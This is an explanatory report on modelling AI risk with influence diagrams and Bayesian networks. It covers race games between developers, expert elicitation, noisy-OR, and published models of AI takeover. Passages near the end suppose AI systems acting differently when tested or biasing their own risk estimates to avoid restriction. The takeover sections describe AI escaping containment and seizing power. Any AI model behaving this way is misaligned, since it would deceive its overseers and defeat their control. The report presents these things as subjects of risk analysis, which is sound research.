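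Sometimes the program has to reverse an arrow before it can remove a variable. Suppose the government will know whether developers have cut their testing, but not whether there is a race. The program then has to remove the race before it removes the decision, and testing afterwards, but it can't remove the race while an arrow runs from it to testing. It therefore first reverses that arrow with Bayes' theorem, which gives a 77% chance of a race if testing is cut and a 9% chance if it isn't.

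A decision tree can give the same answers, but the tree for this problem would have 32 endpoints, and one with 50 yes-or-no variables would have more than a quadrillion. Trees also require probabilities in the order in which the decision-maker learns things. In Shenoy's example, a doctor sees a symptom before deciding whether to treat a disease. The tree requires the probability of the disease given the symptom, but doctors usually know the probability of the symptom given the disease. With an influence diagram, the doctor can enter the probabilities she knows and let the program calculate the reverse.

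Decision trees work better than influence diagrams when different futures involve different decisions. For example, a government has to decide whether to hunt for a stolen model only if someone has stolen one, and in a tree that choice appears only on the branches with a theft. In an influence diagram, every future must contain the same decisions and events, so the modeller has to add a dummy option such as "nothing to decide". Shenoy considers this awkward and inefficient when the futures differ greatly in their decisions and events, as they probably do in many AI policy problems.

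### How much is it worth to know?

If the government learns beforehand whether there is a race, it buys security only if there is one. Its expected loss is then 0.3 × 69.5 + 0.7 × 8.3 = 26.7, compared with 32.6 without that knowledge, so the value of the information is about 5.9 units. All of this gain comes from cases without a race, where the government no longer spends 10 units on security that prevents only 1.5 units of expected harm.

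This is the most anyone should pay to find out. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*, recommend the same calculation for deciding how much research on AI risk is worth, since no study can do better than perfect information. Most studies do much worse. An intelligence source that is right about the race 80% of the time, whether or not there is one, is worth 2.9 units. A source that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing. When it reports that there is no race, the probability of a race falls only from 30% to 22.2%, and better security is worth buying at any probability above 21.7%, so the government would buy it whatever the source reported.

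Information can also change a decision and still be worth very little. In Shenoy's medical example, the best policy is to treat only patients who show the symptom, which has an expected utility of 7.99 on a scale from 0 to 10. With the same figures, a doctor who never looked for the symptom would treat nobody, with an expected utility of 7.94.

For the government, finding out whether testing is cut is worth 5.5 units, almost as much as finding out whether there is a race. It may well be easier too, since an inspector can visit a laboratory and count the tests, while "racing" is partly a matter of intentions. The inspection has to happen before the theft, though, while the government can still decide whether to buy security. The two values can't be added together, because a government that already knows whether there is a race gains nothing from learning about testing. Whatever it learns about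 testing, it should buy security if there is a race and not otherwise.

The same calculation works for uncertainty about the model's own numbers. Suppose the disputed 20% in the incident table is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The average is still 20%, so the government still buys. If research could show which figure was right before the government decided, the government would save about 4.2 units if the answer was 10%, so the research would be worth half that, or about 2.1 units. On these invented figures, the government should spend more on watching the developers than on studying how dangerous a theft would be.

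### Losses that nobody can price

The break-even calculation can settle a decision despite disagreement about the value of prevention, as long as every plausible value is on the same side of the break-even point. Barrett and Baum found published estimates of the value of preventing human extinction that ranged from $600 trillion to infinity.

If extinction is assigned an infinite loss, any option that leaves some chance of extinction has an infinite expected loss, so the formula gives the same result for a risk of 2% as for a risk of 3%. A very large finite loss causes a different problem. If the loss is $600 trillion, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a billion is worth $600,000. No expert can estimate a probability that precisely, so the recommendation depends on differences too small for anyone to judge.

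Barrett and Baum suggest getting round this with cost-effectiveness analysis, in which the analyst fixes the goal, here avoiding the catastrophe, and looks for the cheapest way to reduce the catastrophe's probability. In the example, better security costs 7.5 units for each percentage point of risk it removes. Suppose an agreement between the developers costs 5 units and lowers the chance of a race from 30% to 20%. It removes 0.92 percentage points of risk at 5.4 units per point, so it is more cost-effective than better security.

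But the two policies interact. Security helps mostly in races, and the agreement makes races less likely. With the agreement in place, security removes only 0.93 percentage points of risk instead of 1.33, and its cost rises to 10.7 units per point. If the loss from a catastrophe is set at 1,000 units, removing a percentage point is worth 10, so a government that has secured the agreement should not buy the security as well. Ranking the policies separately by cost-effectiveness would miss this interaction, which is a good reason to keep the diagram even when nobody will assign a loss to the catastrophe.

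Cost-effectiveness analysis still can't determine how much to spend in total. Somebody has to set a budget, or a risk threshold that caps the probability of the harm, and either choice is a value judgement in another form.

### Whose losses count?

An influence diagram must have a single measure of value. This rule is reasonable when one person or organisation decides, but AI policy involves companies, governments and the public, who face different losses and want different things.

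Suppose a developer makes the decision about security but would pay for only 300 of the 1,000 units of harm. The security then saves the developer 4 units and costs it 10, so it refuses, although society would gain. To change that decision, a liability law would have to make the developer responsible for at least the break-even loss of 754 units, or a government could offer a subsidy of slightly more than 6 units.

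When parties disagree about values and compensation won't settle the disagreement, the analyst can solve the diagram once for each party. If they all prefer the same option, their disagreement doesn't matter for this decision. If they don't, the diagram can show whether they differ about values or about probabilities, but it can't determine whose values should take priority.

### Two developers in a race

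Developers choose whether to race, and each one's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. The example so far leaves this out, because it treats the race as a chance event with a probability of 30%. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2003) extended influence diagrams to several decision-makers, each with its own decision nodes and value nodes.

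Suppose developers A and B each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to rush a new model or take care. Being first is worth 100 units. If only one rushes, it comes first, and otherwise each has an even chance. The probability of an incident is 1% if both take care, 8% if one rushes and 10% if both do. Most of the increase comes when one developer rushes, because one careless developer is enough to cause an incident. If an incident occurs, each developer loses 1,000 units, whoever caused it.

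The diagram has a rectangle for each developer's choice, circles for the incident and for who comes first, and a diamond for each developer's payoff. Arrows run from both choices to both events, and from the events to the payoffs. If both developers take care, each developer's expected payoff is 0.5 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 40.

| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 40 each | A −80, B 20 |
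| A rushes | A 20, B −80 | −50 each |

A's best choice now depends on B's, since A should take care if B does and rush if B rushes. Instead of a single best choice, the model gives Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices in which no decider can do better by changing only its own. Both developers taking care is one equilibrium. Both rushing is another, although it leaves each developer 90 units worse off. In a third, each developer chooses at random and rushes 40% of the time. A should take care only if it thinks B is at least 60% likely to do the same.

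So the diagram gives the incident a probability of 1% or 10%, depending on which of the first two equilibria the developers end up in, but it gives no reason to expect either. Game theorists have stricter tests that rule out some equilibria. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) applies such tests to multi-agent diagrams and describes open-source software for computing equilibria. The usual tests rule out neither equilibrium here, because in both a developer who switched alone would be worse off.

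Adding an arrow from A's choice to B's decision can change the outcome, because B then sees what A chose before making its own choice. B will take care if A does and rush if A rushes. A can predict this, so it compares its payoff if both take care (40) with its payoff if both rush (−50) and takes care, and then B does too. This supports letting rivals inspect one another's safety work, but the argument depends on how much of the harm the developers bear. If each lost only 400 units in an incident, rushing would bring a higher payoff whatever the other did, and both would rush with or without inspections. In this example, inspections can help only if each developer would lose more than about 714 units.

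The conference version of the paper, Koller and Milch (2001), explains how to tell from the arrows which decisions a program must solve together. One decision relies on another if the decider needs to know how the other will choose. When A and B choose at the same time, each decision relies on the other, so the program must solve them together. When B sees what A did, B's decision doesn't rely on A's, so the program can solve B's first and then A's.

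This can save a lot of computation. In Koller and Milch's example, landowners on both sides of a new road each decide what to build, seeing only some of what their neighbours have built. With only four owners, a standard method would need a table of about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries. Koller and Milch split the game into pairs of owners who face each other across the road, and solved it for 34 owners in under an hour and a half.

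To learn something from another decider's action, an observer may also need to know how the other decides. In Koller and Milch's example of a card game, one player sees the other's bet but not the card. The player can infer something about the card from the bet only by knowing how often the other bluffs. Similarly, if A releases a model after private safety tests, B can infer that the tests went well only if it knows that A would have held the model back otherwise.

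Ignoring the information in rivals' choices can be expensive. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, describes how oil companies used a bidding model that assumed competitors' bids contained no new information about a lease's value. The winner of an auction was likely to be the company that had overestimated the oil, and the faulty assumption cost the industry many extra millions of dollars on the Gulf Coast. Similarly, if only one developer is willing to release a certain kind of model, it should perhaps consider what the others found in their tests.

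The decision-maker in a diagram can also be an AI system, and researchers use causal influence diagrams for the separate purpose of studying an AI agent's incentives.

A multi-agent diagram needs more inputs than one with a single decision-maker, because it must include every party's values as well as the probability of every event. The equilibrium calculation also assumes that the parties know one another's values and reason correctly about them, but real developers may misjudge how much a rival cares about safety. If A wrongly believes that B is only 50% likely to take care, A will rush, and B may then rush too, even though both would have preferred to be careful.

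## Where do the numbers come from when the event has never happened?

The nine numbers in the four-event network are invented. A modeller who wants real ones can turn to tests of AI systems, records of past incidents, and experts. Jackson and colleagues discussed these three sources with 22 specialists at a workshop. Each source has serious gaps for AI.

### Tests, records and experts

Most tests are benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which developers score their systems. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes such tests as the empirical basis for a network's probabilities. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat, but a score only shows what a system can do. A network's probabilities must cover whether somebody uses the system that way and whether harm follows, and no formula converts a 60% score on a hacking benchmark into the probability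 that a criminal gang breaks into a power company. Workshop participants also worried that systems may recognise a test and behave differently, that developers may report results selectively, and that the best systems now score so close to the maximum on some benchmarks that the scores can't distinguish between them.

Incident records describe real harm, but they rarely contain the data needed to estimate a probability. *Toward Risk Thresholds* recounts a case from early 2025, documented by Anthropic, in which a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding up to $500,000. This proves that such an attack is possible. To estimate how likely one is to succeed, we would also need to know how many people tried the same thing and failed, and to estimate AI's contribution, how many would have succeeded without it. Jackson and colleagues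 note that databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. Attacks without AI are also disappearing as a comparison group, and once most attackers use AI routinely, researchers may have to measure uplift (the increase in risk due to access to AI) in experiments with recruited participants.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk. The bound is loose, because if an attack had a 14% chance of happening each year, there would still be a 5% chance of 20 years without one. The recent lack of attacks is also weak evidence about a future in which attackers have better tools.

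That leaves experts, on whom modellers in other fields also rely heavily. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) cites a review of networks for environmental risk in which 59 of 69 models used expert judgement for at least some of their numbers, and 18 used nothing else. Experts on AI risk have less experience to draw on, because nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, whereas an ecologist has usually seen a fish stock collapse. The workshop participants thought that meaningful estimates require people who understand both AI and the relevant field, such as virology or network security, and there are few such people. Generalists with a good forecasting record might partly replace them, but it is unclear whether they can judge how much an AI system helps with a particular step of a cyberattack. Experts also need some data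 to anchor their judgement, so the gaps in the tests and records affect their estimates too.

The sources can be combined. Suppose experts put the chance of theft during a race at 50%, and the modeller gives this opinion the same weight as observing five thefts in ten races. If five real races then pass without a theft, the estimate becomes 5 out of 15, or 33%. Statisticians call the starting opinion a prior. For a catastrophic incident there are hardly any observations to add, so the final estimate is still mostly the prior.

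### How fast the tables grow

Even willing experts can't answer an unlimited number of questions. If an event has *n* parents and all of them are yes-or-no events, its conditional probability table has 2ⁿ rows: 4 for two parents, 16 for four and 1,024 for ten. Events with more states make matters worse. Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, give the example of a three-state event with three parents, each also with three states. Its table has 81 entries, and a fourth such parent brings it to 243. (Since each row adds up to 100%, experts would have to supply two-thirds of these.)

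The questions also get harder. For a single row of a ten-parent table, an expert might have to estimate the chance of an incident if the developers race and cut testing, nobody has stolen any weights, the regulator is weak but the customers are careful, and five more conditions hold. A thorough interviewer would ask for a lowest, a highest and a best estimate, and how confident the expert is, then repeat the questions after a group discussion. For 1,024 rows, this comes to 8,192 answers from each expert.

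Even a small network can require more values than experts have time to supply. Blomaard and colleagues describe a network for the abundance of pollinating insects in the UK, for which ten experts supplied 32 values. The organisers had wanted more than two states for the parent events, but reduced the number so that the experts could finish in time.

### Redrawing the network

The simplest remedy is to delete the parent with the least influence, which halves the number of rows if that parent is a yes-or-no event. Experts generally find it easier to say which parent matters least than to give a probability.

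A modeller can also put intermediate events between the parents and the child, which is called divorcing. Suppose that an incident's ten causes are four failures by developers, three gaps in government oversight and three weaknesses in customers' defences. The modeller adds one event for each group, such as "oversight fails", and draws arrows to the incident only from these three. The tables for the three new events and the incident have 16, 8, 8 and 8 rows, or 40 in total instead of 1,024. The drawback is that the incident then depends on each group only through its summary event. The network can't represent a developer's lapse that is dangerous only when a particular law is missing, so causes that interact strongly belong in the same group.

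Drury and colleagues tested several such methods on a 24-row table that gives the probability of anxiety depending on depression, high blood pressure, sex and hours of sleep. The table comes from a network based on 205,087 Spanish health records, so they could compare each method's estimates with the right answers. Dividing a method's error score by 24 gives its average error per row.

| Method | Probabilities needed | Average error, percentage points |
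|---|---|---|
| Full table | 24 | 0 |
| Delete one parent | 12 | 2.7 |
| Merge two parents into one event | 8 | 2.1 |
| Give each parent its own separate mechanism | 9 | 2.3 |
| Let groups of parents share a mechanism | 14 | 1.5 |
| Sort all rows into two kinds by a logical rule | 2 | 5.3 |

Drury and colleagues rank separate mechanisms above merging in their text, but their scores show the opposite. All of these errors are best cases, because a computer chose the numbers that came closest to a table it already had, and experts who don't know the answer will do worse. An error of two points is also large for a rare event. A single table about anxiety is weak evidence about which method would suit AI risk.

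### Calculating some rows from others

Another group of methods keeps the network as it is and calculates most of the rows from a few that experts supply. These methods work for events whose states have a natural order, such as a low, medium or high intensity of racing.

With InterBeta, experts fill in only two rows, one with every parent in its best state and one with every parent in its worst. The software fits a beta distribution to each row. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Every other row gets a weight *W* between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and the software mixes the two curves accordingly:

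α = *W* × α(best) + (1 − *W*) × α(worst)

It does the same for β, then cuts the resulting curve into equal slices, one for each state of the child. *W* depends on how many parents are in good states, and experts can give some parents more influence than others.

In the ranked nodes method, experts give each parent a weight and choose how much the result should vary, and the software centres a bell curve on the weighted average of the parents' states. Experts have to find suitable weights by trial and error, although an automated version calculates them from 2(*n* + 1) completed table rows for *n* parents, or 22 rows for ten parents. A third method, functional interpolation, requires a row for every combination of the parents' best and worst states. If all the parents are yes-or-no, those rows make up the whole table, so the method saves work only when some parents have more than two states.

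Blomaard and colleagues compared the three methods on tables that experts had filled in completely. On the largest, from a network about polar bears, InterBeta with two rows came closer to the experts' table than either of the other methods. Adding one weight per parent cut its error by nearly 30%, and this version still needed 96% fewer inputs than the full table. Here too a computer picked the best possible weights, and Blomaard and colleagues know of no structured procedure for getting such weights from people. *Probabilistic ecological risk assessment for deep‐sea mining* used the best-and-worst approach in a working model of harm to the Pacific seabed.

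Interpolation relies on the probabilities changing smoothly between the two extreme rows. In the four-event network, the chance of an incident is 0.2% with neither cause and 20% with both. A halfway estimate for one cause would be 10.1%, but the table has 4%.

### Noisy-OR

For yes-or-no events, the best-known shortcut is noisy-OR. It treats each cause as a separate attempt to bring about the effect. If cause 1 alone would succeed with probability *p*₁, cause 2 with probability *p*₂ and so on, the effect is absent only when every cause that is present fails to act. Its probability is therefore one minus the product of the chances of failure:

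P(effect) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

The product includes only the causes that are present. Modellers often add a "leak", a small probability that the effect occurs for some reason outside the diagram. For ten causes, they then need 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

In the four-event network, the leak is 0.2%, which is the chance of an incident when testing is not cut and no theft occurs. With exactly one of these causes, the chance is 4%. To match this, each cause must have a 3.81% chance of producing an incident by itself, since 1 − 0.998 × 0.9619 is 4%. With both causes, noisy-OR gives 1 − 0.998 × 0.9619 × 0.9619, or 7.7%, compared with 20% in the original table.

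| How the incident table is filled | One cause | Both causes | Total risk | Risk removed by better security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, row by row | 4% | 20% | 3.59% | 1.33 points |
| Noisy-OR | 4% | 7.7% | 2.06% | 0.41 points |
| Halfway between the extremes | 10.1% | 20% | 5.10% | 1.10 points |

With the noisy-OR numbers in the last column, the government would reverse its decision to buy better security, because the security prevents only 4.1 units of expected loss and its price is 10. It would buy the security only if an incident cost more than about 2,430 units. The modeller built the network largely because theft and cut testing are much worse together than apart, and noisy-OR removes most of that interaction.

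No choice of numbers for noisy-OR fits all the rows. If the modeller raises the numbers until the row with both causes reaches 20%, the rows with one cause rise to 10.6% and the total risk rises to 5.2%.

Noisy-OR suits causes that work separately, as when several criminal groups attack the same company without knowing of one another. It is wrong when safeguards back one another up, because one failure then does little harm but a second is disastrous. Developers and regulators deliberately layer safeguards in this way, so for AI risk noisy-OR will often give too low a probability when several things go wrong at once. Blomaard and colleagues cite a study in which a version for events with more than two states fitted up to half the probability tables well in two of three networks. That is a respectable result for a shortcut, but a modeller without the full table for an event can't tell whether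 noisy-OR fits it.

A reasonable compromise is to use noisy-OR for most causes and ask directly about the few combinations that experts consider special. Ten causes form 45 pairs, and if three pairs interact, the modeller needs 14 numbers instead of 11 (and a rule for what happens when the special pairs overlap). Drury and colleagues quote similar British government guidance, which recommends making quick estimates first and holding formal interviews only for the quantities that turn out to matter. In the four-event network, halving the 20% in the row with both causes lowers the total risk by 1.24 percentage points, while halving the 4% in both single-cause rows lowers it by 0.50 and halving the 0.2% lowers it by 0.06. Experts should therefore spend their time first on the row with both causes, the only row that noisy-OR lets a modeller skip.

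### Asking experts and pooling their answers

Expert elicitation uses formal procedures to get probabilities from people while trying to limit overconfidence and the influence of the most outspoken participant. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert first makes a private estimate. The group then discusses the evidence, each expert privately revises the estimate, and the organisers combine the final estimates mathematically. Murray and colleagues use this protocol for AI risk. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a facilitator instead guides the experts as they adjust a combined estimate until everyone accepts it.

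The statistician Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. To get a high weight, an expert must give ranges that contain the truth about as often as they should (nine times out of ten for a 90% range) and are narrow enough to be useful. Weighting experts this way doesn't always make a difference. In the pollinator study, the ten experts' scores on the test questions did not differ significantly, and the organisers used equal weights. The method is also harder to apply to AI catastrophe, because test questions have to be about things that have already happened, such as last year's benchmark scores. Someone may be very good at predicting those and have no special insight into whether a stolen model leads to disaster.

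How the analyst combines the experts' estimates can matter as much as who gives them. Suppose one expert gives an incident a 2% chance and another gives it 40%. The ordinary average is 21%, but converting the probabilities to odds and taking their geometric mean gives 10.4%. The ordinary average of estimates for a rare catastrophe depends mostly on the highest ones, so one alarmed expert can determine the group's result. If the experts supply whole distributions, averaging them produces one peak near 2% and another near 40%, with very little in between. A reader who sees only the 21% could mistake it for a shared opinion, though neither expert considers it likely.

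In a network, averaging experts' estimates before calculating the result can give a different answer from averaging afterwards. Suppose expert A puts the chance of theft at 10% and the chance of an incident after a theft at 2%, while expert B says 50% and 30%. Averaging each estimate first gives 30% × 16% = 4.8% for a theft followed by an incident. Calculating each expert's result first gives 0.2% and 15%, which average 7.6%. The second figure is higher because B is more pessimistic about both steps, and averaging the steps separately ignores this pattern. Jackson and colleagues write that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and consider this assumption rarely justified.

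It is usually better, then, to run the network once for each expert and pool the results. This also helps with a problem that Murray and colleagues describe. When a modeller splits an attack into many small steps, each expert may imagine a different way of carrying them out, so the combined figures may not correspond to any coherent attack. Keeping each expert's numbers together at least lets the analyst see whose scenario leads to which result.

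### Conditional trees

All this assumes that the modeller already knows which events to ask about. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, let experts propose the events. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with an excellent forecasting record. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the study defined as a population below 5,000. Each then named events that would substantially change that probability and were at least 10% likely, in some cases given an earlier event in the tree.

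The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it did or did not happen. From these estimates the researchers calculated how much a forecaster could expect to change their estimate of extinction on learning the answer to each question. A question about an almost impossible event scores low, even if the event would greatly change the forecaster's estimate. McCaslin and colleagues call this score the value of information, but in an influence diagram that term refers to how much the information would improve a decision, not how much it would change a belief.

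They compared 13 of their questions with the 10 most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.025). For later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.34% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

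The comparison somewhat favours the new questions, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them and aren't trying to learn about extinction. Even the most informative event from these interviews scored only 6.34%, and would leave a forecaster with most of their original uncertainty. The scores also depend on eight people's guesses about how they would change their minds. The researchers hope to check those guesses when the first questions come due in 2030.

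Such conditional probabilities can be difficult to interpret. One question concerned AI systems depriving people of basic rights or services by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voters from voting in a national election. The experts considered extinction more than twice as likely if this happened. Will Aldred, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary, found this surprising, since such a scare might push governments to act. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered for each event, and that in another study a similar group expected deadly or very costly accidents to lower the risk. The event is evidence that AI is dangerous, which raises the probability of extinction, but it may also cause a political response that lowers it. A single conditional probability combines the two effects, whereas a network with a separate node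 for the response would at least show which of them the experts disagree about.

Conditional forecasts can also reveal inconsistencies. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance, and puts the chance of extinction at 30% if the event happens and 10% if it doesn't. Their overall probability of extinction should then be 14%. If they said 17% at the start of the interview, they have to change at least one of the four numbers.

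McCaslin and colleagues call conditional trees simplified Bayesian networks. Their main results consider one indicator at a time, which is enough to fill in the probability table for a node with one parent but not for a node with several. The method also takes a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully worded questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus, in *Conditional Trees* (2024), has since opened the extinction question and four of the indicators to the public, asking for forecasts of extinction both with and without each indicator. Each answer takes much less work to collect this way, but forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction.

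### Can language models supply the numbers?

A language model can fill in 1,024 rows of a probability table in minutes. Jackson and colleagues describe several attempts to use one as a source of probabilities. Capstick and colleagues built AutoElicit, in which a language model proposes priors for the weights in a statistical model that predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of factors. Human experts can improve the priors by adding what they know in ordinary language. They tested AutoElicit on tasks such as classifying patients, where researchers can compare the predictions with what happened. The events in an AI risk network are much vaguer, and the network needs rows of a probability table rather than priors for the weights in a formula.

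Selby and colleagues also found that language models can produce informative priors, and that telling a model to answer as a particular kind of expert helped. But the models did better on subjects that are well represented in their training data, different models gave inconsistent answers, and without known outcomes it was hard to tell which answers were good. These results are discouraging for unprecedented events, which are almost by definition poorly represented in any data. On cybersecurity, Quarks and colleagues got estimates that were consistent with one another and moved in plausible directions. Consistency is a low standard for a Bayesian network, because its tables can't contradict one another, and nobody has yet shown that the figures are accurate.

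Murray and colleagues use simulated experts alongside human ones, but a panel of simulated experts can look more reliable than it is. Averaging ten independent estimates reduces the typical error by 68%. If all ten come from the same language model under different names, their errors will be similar. With a correlation of 0.8 between those errors, averaging reduces the typical error by only 9%.

The more fundamental objection is that AI systems would be estimating their own risks. Jackson and colleagues call this circular, because the estimator has the same architecture as the systems under assessment. The milder form of the objection is that errors about AI that a model has learned from its training data will also distort its estimates of AI risk. In the more worrying form, a capable system realises that its answers affect how people will restrict it and gives answers that suit it. Jackson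 and colleagues expect such bias to become more likely as systems improve, but they don't claim that anyone has observed it in risk estimates.

Human experts have these problems too. They read one another's work, and some work for AI companies. But an organiser can choose people with different employers and opinions and question them about their reasons. Using models from several developers would help less if the models had learned from much the same text. Policymakers may also be less willing to accept a threshold based on a machine's estimate, even an accurate one.

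Jackson and colleagues recommend using language models with human oversight, since there are so few human experts. In a network, a language model could draft the whole table, and experts could then concentrate on the rows that most affect the result. The experts should write down their own estimates before they see the draft, or they may just adjust the model's figures by a few points. Researchers could also have language models fill in tables whose correct entries are known, such as the one for anxiety, and measure the errors. Small errors would justify using the model for similar medical tables, but no table of correct entries exists for an AI catastrophe.

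## What have models of AI takeover and loss of control found?

Researchers have built several models to estimate the probability of AI takeover, meaning that AI systems take control of the world from people. The estimates range from under 2% to about 30%. This range comes partly from different beliefs about AI and partly from how the modellers multiply and average their numbers.

### A fault tree without numbers

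Barrett and Baum's 2017 pathways model covers one scenario, in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. Each version builds a more intelligent successor, and this "takeoff" ends in a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people in all respects. The superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

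Six conditions must all hold. Three give the AI its power: a takeoff to superintelligence is possible, somebody creates a seed AI, and containment fails. The other three make it dangerous: people fail to give it safe goals, it doesn't make its goals safe itself, and nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

Below these conditions, the tree splits into more specific routes. A seed AI could have a new design, be a copy of a whole human brain, or come about in some other way. Copying a brain requires scanning it, translating the scan into a digital form and simulating the result, so an AND gate joins these three steps. Takeoff can be too fast for people to intervene or slow enough that they can. Either kind can come from more hardware, better hardware or better software.

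The tree includes three kinds of attempt to make the AI's goals safe: proving before launch that they are safe, training the AI as it grows, and anything else. Each can fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation has a mistake, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can occur before or during takeoff, giving 30 separate ways to fail.

Barrett and Baum then attach five interventions, using the decision nodes of an influence diagram.

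| Intervention | Where it acts |
|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research | Each type of seed AI project, and the decision to build without containment |
| Encouraging safety research | All 30 ways in which attempts at safe goals can fail |
| Enhancing human abilities, for example with brain implants | The three kinds of slow takeoff |
| Confining the AI | Its escape from containment |
| Having some AIs restrain others | Its escape from containment |

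The model has no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum considered many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

Two gates in Barrett and Baum's model are labelled "AND/OR?", because nobody knows whether one good safety measure would be enough or several would have to work together. If there were four measures and each failed half the time, independently of the rest, the chance of overall failure would be 6% if any one measure were enough and 94% if all four had to work. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate a probability, which would at least include this uncertainty in the result. Their text also describes containment failure inconsistently. It joins the two parts, an unchecked takeoff and the failure to contain the finished superintelligence, first with "or" and then with "and". Only "and" makes sense, because there would be a superintelligence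 to contain only if the takeoff had gone unchecked. If each part had a 50% chance, the probability of containment failure would be 25% with "and" and 75% with "or".

The tree also leaves out some dependence that the text describes. Training an AI as it grows is possible only in a slow takeoff, so a fast takeoff makes containment and safe goals fail together. Anyone who added probabilities to the tree would have to make takeoff speed a shared parent of both failures, or the estimated risk would be too low.

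### A map of the disputed questions

The Modelling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which began publishing its work in 2021, built on a diagram of disputed hypotheses that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew in 2019. It aimed to show how the disagreements depend on one another. For example, people disagree about whether advanced AI will pursue goals like an agent. Their answer affects whether they expect it to modify itself, which affects how fast they expect its abilities to grow, and so how likely they think a catastrophe is.

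The map consists of modules, each with its own nodes and arrows. The input modules cover neuroscience, AI methods, hardware, competition to be first, and arguments by analogy, such as comparisons with human evolution. They feed into modules on the routes to very capable AI, on sudden jumps in ability, and on whether training could produce a system that pursues goals of its own. Other modules represent safety research programmes. The map ends in two kinds of failure. In one, a single AI system or a coalition seizes control and causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In the other, people gradually lose control without anyone having to seize it.

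The map's arrows show which beliefs are relevant to which others. Many don't point from cause to effect, so the map is better for updating on evidence than for estimating what a policy would achieve.

The project planned to collect probabilities from experts and calculate the outcomes by random sampling, but it quantified only a small part of the map. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article from the project, describes a working model with about 150 objects in Analytica, a program for building influence diagrams. The model's only detailed scenario is a chain of six premises by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

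### Carlsmith's chain

Carlsmith published the chain in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which concerns AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their own strategic position. He estimated the probability that each premise would be true by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
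| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially useful ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has lost power permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
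| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He later raised his total from about 5% to about 10%. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates found no published account of which premises had changed. Small changes could explain the increase, since adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises brings the total to 12%.

The funder Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report, and most of them supplied their own probabilities. The Analytica model includes these and lets users enter their own. The reviewers' median estimate was 9.15%, but the estimates varied very widely. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept the division into these six premises.

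The model then combines the chain with "outside view" arguments, which are based on how similar predictions have turned out. For example, people have often predicted catastrophes that didn't happen and overestimated new technologies. Users rate how strongly such arguments support the risk and choose how much weight to give them. At a later workshop, participants recommended giving them as much weight as the chain. No data determine these weights, so the final figure summarises the user's opinions.

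The article's case for building such models anyway rests partly on a model's success in a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Oil companies, environmental groups, fishing interests and public agencies had disagreed for decades about what to do with the platforms. Once they had a shared model to argue over, 20 of 22 organisations supported the same plan. That is encouraging, though the platforms already existed and people could inspect them.

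### A network of eleven events

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, held an essay contest on the probability of AI catastrophe. In one entry, *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, Pilditch replaced the chain with a full Bayesian network, arguing that a chain cannot represent causes with several effects or effects with several causes.

Five of the network's eleven events have no parents. These are their central probabilities for 2070:

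| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A workable design for artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 65% |
| Building it is feasible and affordable | 65% |
| Its users can't recognise its dangerous features | 50% |
| The system it runs in gives it the means to cause an existential catastrophe | 20% |
| Its users don't understand that system well | 40% |

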